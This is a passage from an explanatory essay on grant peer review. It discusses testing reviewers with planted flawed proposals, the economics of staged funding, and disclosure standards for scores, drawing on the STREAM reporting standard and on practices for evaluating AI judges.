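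Ho and colleagues and Thorne and colleagues tested AI judges in this way, and the same design would work for people. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, ran a related exercise in which 75 public health professors scored short descriptions of proposals that each had a correct rating. Those who had watched a training video scored more accurately and agreed with each other more. The exercise tested whether they used the scale properly but didn't test whether they found flaws. The wider evidence on training is also weak. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten controlled trials that found no clear evidence of effective methods.

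Measuring reviewers' catch rate precisely takes many planted proposals. If a panel catches 12 of 20 flaws, its estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If it catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. A small funder would have to pool results over several rounds. It should also tell reviewers in advance that some proposals are tests, because they are giving their time in good faith. That warning may make them more alert than usual, which would inflate the measured rate.

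### Paying for one decisive experiment first

For some proposals, the cheapest way to settle a disagreement between reviewers is to run an experiment. The funder first pays for a small test of the link the mechanism most depends on, and releases the rest only if the result fits the mechanism. In the catalyst case, that means heating fresh catalyst in the inert gas before paying for a long study of deposits.

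Testing mechanisms before funding full projects can save money. Suppose that 30 proposals would each cost $100,000 to carry out in full, and that ten of them have correct mechanisms. Funding them all would cost $3 million, or $300,000 per correct mechanism. If a $5,000 test passes nine of the ten correct mechanisms and four of the 20 wrong ones, testing all 30 costs $150,000 and funding the 13 that pass costs $1.3 million. The total is $1.45 million, or about $161,000 per correct mechanism, but the test rejects one correct mechanism.

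The test saves money only if proposals can fail it. If the funder paid for a short version of Proposal A's measurements, all 30 proposals would probably pass, and the funder would spend an extra $150,000 for nothing. CAST shows a more serious risk. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths, so a pilot that measured only suppression would have been falsely reassuring.

The recommendation to use staged funding is based on cost and logic, and these figures don't come from a trial of staged funding. It suits research in which a small test is quick and informative. It works poorly for research on slow outcomes, such as whether a treatment prevents deaths over ten years, because no small experiment can substitute for measuring the outcome. It also delays every project and adds a second decision to each, so a funder might reserve it for proposals on which reviewers dispute a particular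 link.

### What a published score should disclose

A reader who sees that experts gave a proposal 8 out of 10 needs to know how they arrived at the number. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as how evaluators built a test and how they interpreted the results. The parts on grading apply equally well to research proposals. For human graders, the standard asks a report to give:

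- the graders' qualifications, number and affiliations, and how the evaluators recruited them
- who wrote the rubric and whether anyone independent checked it
- the grading instructions, and whether grading was blind
- how many people graded each item independently, and how they settled disagreements
- a statistic for how far they agreed

If an AI judge did the grading, the report should name the model, describe any changes to it, include a sample prompt, and state how many times the judge graded each answer. It should also state whether anyone compared the judge's grades with those of human experts, and how well they matched.

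McCaslin and colleagues write that AI developers' reports often omit basic details of method. They give the example of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, which OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers in its report on the o3 model. OpenAI wanted to make the test harder and more realistic, and may have succeeded. But open-ended answers need a grader, so the result now also depends on the choice of grader and rubric.

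A report should give reviewers' agreement before discussion and state how many items the evaluators removed. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues reported both the near-chance agreement before discussion and the much higher estimate for the pairs left after filtering. A reader who saw only the second figure would overestimate how much the reviewers initially agreed. The report should also say whether the proposals covered the full range of quality, since agreement tends to look worse among the best proposals.

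The report should also give agreement for each criterion, because a high average can hide disagreement on the one that matters most. Suppose graders agree 95% of the time on each of nine easy criteria, such as whether a proposal has a timeline, but only 55% of the time on the most important one, whether its experiment could separate two explanations. Their average agreement would still be 91%.

Hullman asks the designers of automated review tools to state what each signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform, when it fails, how people may misread it and how authors may adapt to it. For the catalyst rubric, a funder might write that the score helps choose which proposals experts read first, that it fails when a proposal mentions a planned test without describing it, and that readers may mistake it for the probability that the mechanism is right. The funder could also publish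 how many links in the mechanism someone has observed, so that a high score doesn't hide an untested mechanism.

Writing this down takes little work if the evaluators kept records. But STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can comply even if the evaluation is badly flawed. A funder could fully disclose a rubric that doesn't require a test of the mechanism, and the disclosure would help only if someone read the criteria and objected.
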